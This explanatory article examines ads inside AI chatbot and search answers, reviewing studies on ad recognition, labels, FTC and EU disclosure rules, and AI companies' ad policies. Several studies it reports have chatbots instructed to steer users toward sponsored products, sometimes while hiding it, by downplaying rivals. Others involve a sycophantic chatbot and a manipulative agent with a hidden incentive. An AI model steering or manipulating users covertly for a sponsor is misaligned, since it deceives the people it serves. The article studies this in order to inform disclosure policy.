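Google's ads should be easier to spot than the ones Tang and colleagues tested. Google puts its ads in separate units or entries with their own labels, while Tang and colleagues hid theirs in the middle of a reply and put the label at the end. But their chatbot mentioned products almost eight times per conversation, which may have made the ads easier to notice than occasional ones would be.

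In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Liao, Sun and Evans (2026) tested a format closer to Google's. They showed 303 people ads in one of four positions, with or without a disclosure. People were less likely to recognise an ad inside an AI overview, even with the disclosure. Those who were worse at recognising the ad were also keener to buy the product. Unnoticed ads may persuade better, or people who like a product may be less inclined to think they are seeing an ad.

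*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people chose, which the two experiments above did not. In the study, 2,012 e-book readers in the United States each picked a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion should have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

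| How the books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

For the detection score, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The 35.1% in the labelled group therefore doesn't mean that everyone else missed the labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that some people saw "Sponsored" but did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments.

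The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels together, but this difference could be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. The comparison is also weaker than the others, because the researchers tested the labelled version in February 2026, about three weeks after the unlabelled one.

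Putting sponsored books first in the chatbot's carousel had little effect compared with search. Most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. When told to persuade, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each of the others, and they rarely made outright false claims. Flat descriptions of the other books and caveats about them were more strongly linked to choosing a sponsored book than praise was.

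Google's August carousel, with ordinary product cards, is most like the chatbot with neutral descriptions, so its effect on choices may be small. Conversational Discovery ads could have a larger effect because Gemini tailors their text to the person. Playing down rival products worked best for the chatbots, but Google has not described any instruction to do this, and the method isn't available if Gemini writes the unpaid answer without regard to the ads.

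The people in the experiment were also choosing a free book, and someone buying a fridge would probably compare more carefully. But a real advertiser would choose its audience, whereas Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random.

After choosing, participants could swap the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. So the chatbots had not simply pushed people into choices they didn't value. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the fall could be due to chance.

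Users can defend themselves against this kind of steering by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test from Wu and colleagues on twelve models and added short requests to the user's message. Asking for a table worked best. It cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table makes it harder to describe one option at length and skip over another. But it would not remove ads that Google places around the answer. When AI Mode gave Schwartz a table of foldable phones in November, four ads appeared below it.

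### What happens when people notice

A label can disclose a sponsor's payment or the AI's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a label disclosing purpose in conversations about public policy with 1,500 people. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. Of those who saw this message, 79% remembered it, while 98% of another group remembered a simpler label identifying the chatbot as an AI.

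In the experiment, 29.5% of people who were shown no label said they had seen one. A survey in which 60% of people report seeing "Sponsored" could therefore overstate how many did.

Google could avoid this by asking people to point out the ads. Suppose it shows some people a carousel with a jacket as a labelled ad, and shows others the same carousel with the jacket as an unpaid product. If 60% of the first group pick out the jacket as an ad, but so do 50% of the second, the label has raised the share who identify it as an ad by only ten percentage points.

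Recognition doesn't always weaken an AI's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied 2,610 people who talked to a chatbot designed to agree with them. Warning labels changed what they thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them, which is closer to the result for "Sponsored" labels on books. Recognition may weaken influence more when the subject is policy, because people probably expect to argue about policy and are less on guard when they ask for help.

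Labels that work can reduce trust in more than the ad. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who saw an explanation of an AI agent's manipulative tactics rated its good intentions at 3.5 on average, compared with 5.0 among people who didn't see one. They also rated its advice as more biased. By the end of the study, after the researchers had told everyone about the agent's real incentive, trust in AI generally had fallen in both groups.

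That agent was manipulative, so its users were right to trust it less. Honest ads may also reduce trust. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing that a product was an ad made people see the AI as less neutral, even though they had asked for that product. It also cites a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% of whom said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation.

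Google therefore has a reason to make the label no more noticeable than it has to be, because a more noticeable label could reduce both clicks on the ad and trust in the answer.

### What the disclosure rules require

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has told search companies since 2002 to distinguish ads clearly from unpaid results. In 2013 its staff repeated this in letters to Google, six other general search engines and 17 specialised ones, because paid results had become harder to recognise. The staff wrote that the principle holds whatever form search takes in the future.

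In the 2013 letter, as eWeek quoted it, the staff asked for a text label that explicitly identifies a result as advertising, is large enough to notice, and is close to the result it describes. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the staff also wanted the label directly in front of the ad or at the upper left of a block of ads. The label in Tang and colleagues' experiment was at the bottom right of the reply, so it would not have followed the guidance on placement.

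Engle (2013), who oversaw advertising practices at the FTC, also told the specialised search engines to make clear when results depend partly on payment. A list of recommendations that includes a Highlighted Answer is one such result.

The letters are staff guidance based on the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive practices. Under the standard quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a practice is deceptive if it "misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers" about something that matters to them. The standard sets no percentage, but it doesn't require that most people be misled. If roughly half of shoppers missed Google's labels, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment, that would be more than enough.

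In 2015 the FTC applied the same law to ads that resemble the articles or videos around them, and said people should be able to identify them as advertising. It explained that the format matters because people who know something is an ad may give it less weight or not read it. The same reasoning applies to an ad whose text sounds like the answer above it.

In a 2023 post called *The Luring Test*, later reprinted by NYU, FTC staff argued that generative AI output should distinguish clearly between unpaid and paid content. They also said people should know if an AI is steering them to a product because of a commercial relationship.

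Google's separate, labelled blocks fit this guidance fairly well. The "All products" test is more doubtful, because the heading is ambiguous and shoppers have to rely on the labels on individual products. If those labels are as easy to see as Google implied in its answer, the design may still comply, but the only way to find out is to test it on shoppers.

The word "independent" in the explainer can mislead people even if the label is clearly visible. If Google chose the text for its effect on clicks but told people it was independent, they could give it more weight than it deserves.

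Google has not brought AI Mode ads to the European Union, but it planned to introduce them in the United Kingdom by the end of 2026. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires companies to clearly disclose any paid ads or payments for a higher ranking in their search results. In the UK, the advertising industry's CAP Code requires ads to be obviously identifiable as ads. Both rules would require a clear label on a paid entry in a list of recommendations.

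Some American politicians want more than labels on ads. *Monetizing Intelligence* reports that in 2026 Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about their advertising safeguards. Markey also introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

### What other AI companies chose

Qiu and Mei compared what the main AI companies had published about ads by May 2026. The companies that showed ads in their assistants generally kept them outside the answer.

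| Company and product | Ads with the answer? | Stated policy in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Yes, below it | Labelled and visually separate, with no influence on answers |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Yes, below it | Chosen using the whole conversation, with a text explaining the connection |
| Perplexity | No paid product listings | Companies can't pay to appear among related products |
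| Anthropic, Claude | No | No sponsored links, advertiser influence or unrequested product placements |

Google puts some ads in separate blocks below the answer, as ChatGPT and Copilot do. Highlighted Answers and the August carousel put ads inside the answer, where the layout gives people less help in telling the two apart.

Like Google's explainer, Microsoft's "ad voice" is AI-written text placed next to an ad. But Microsoft describes it as a way to explain why the ad relates to the conversation, which is a smaller claim than offering an independent evaluation of the product.

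OpenAI's claim that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers is easier to believe when the ads appear outside the answers. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, from the advertising industry body NAI, includes screenshots from May of this layout, including one of a Volkswagen ad below an answer. But a screenshot can't show whether the answer would have been the same without the ad. Testing that would require the comparison Qiu and Mei propose, for both OpenAI and Google.

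Perplexity has a commercial interest in shopping, since people can buy products directly through it, but its policy rules out paid places in its product listings, so it has no ads there to label. Anthropic's policy also rules out paid links beside the conversation. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose ads elsewhere on its services, and its official pages mention no paid places in the AI's replies. Someone could therefore tell Meta AI about a holiday and first see a related ad on Instagram.

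Ads are also easier to avoid on some services than on others. *Monetizing Intelligence* reports that when OpenAI introduced ads in February 2026, people could avoid them by paying for a more expensive plan or by accepting fewer messages a day on the free one. Even with these options, OpenAI's ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. Qiu and Mei report that Google shows ads in AI Overviews to all users by default.
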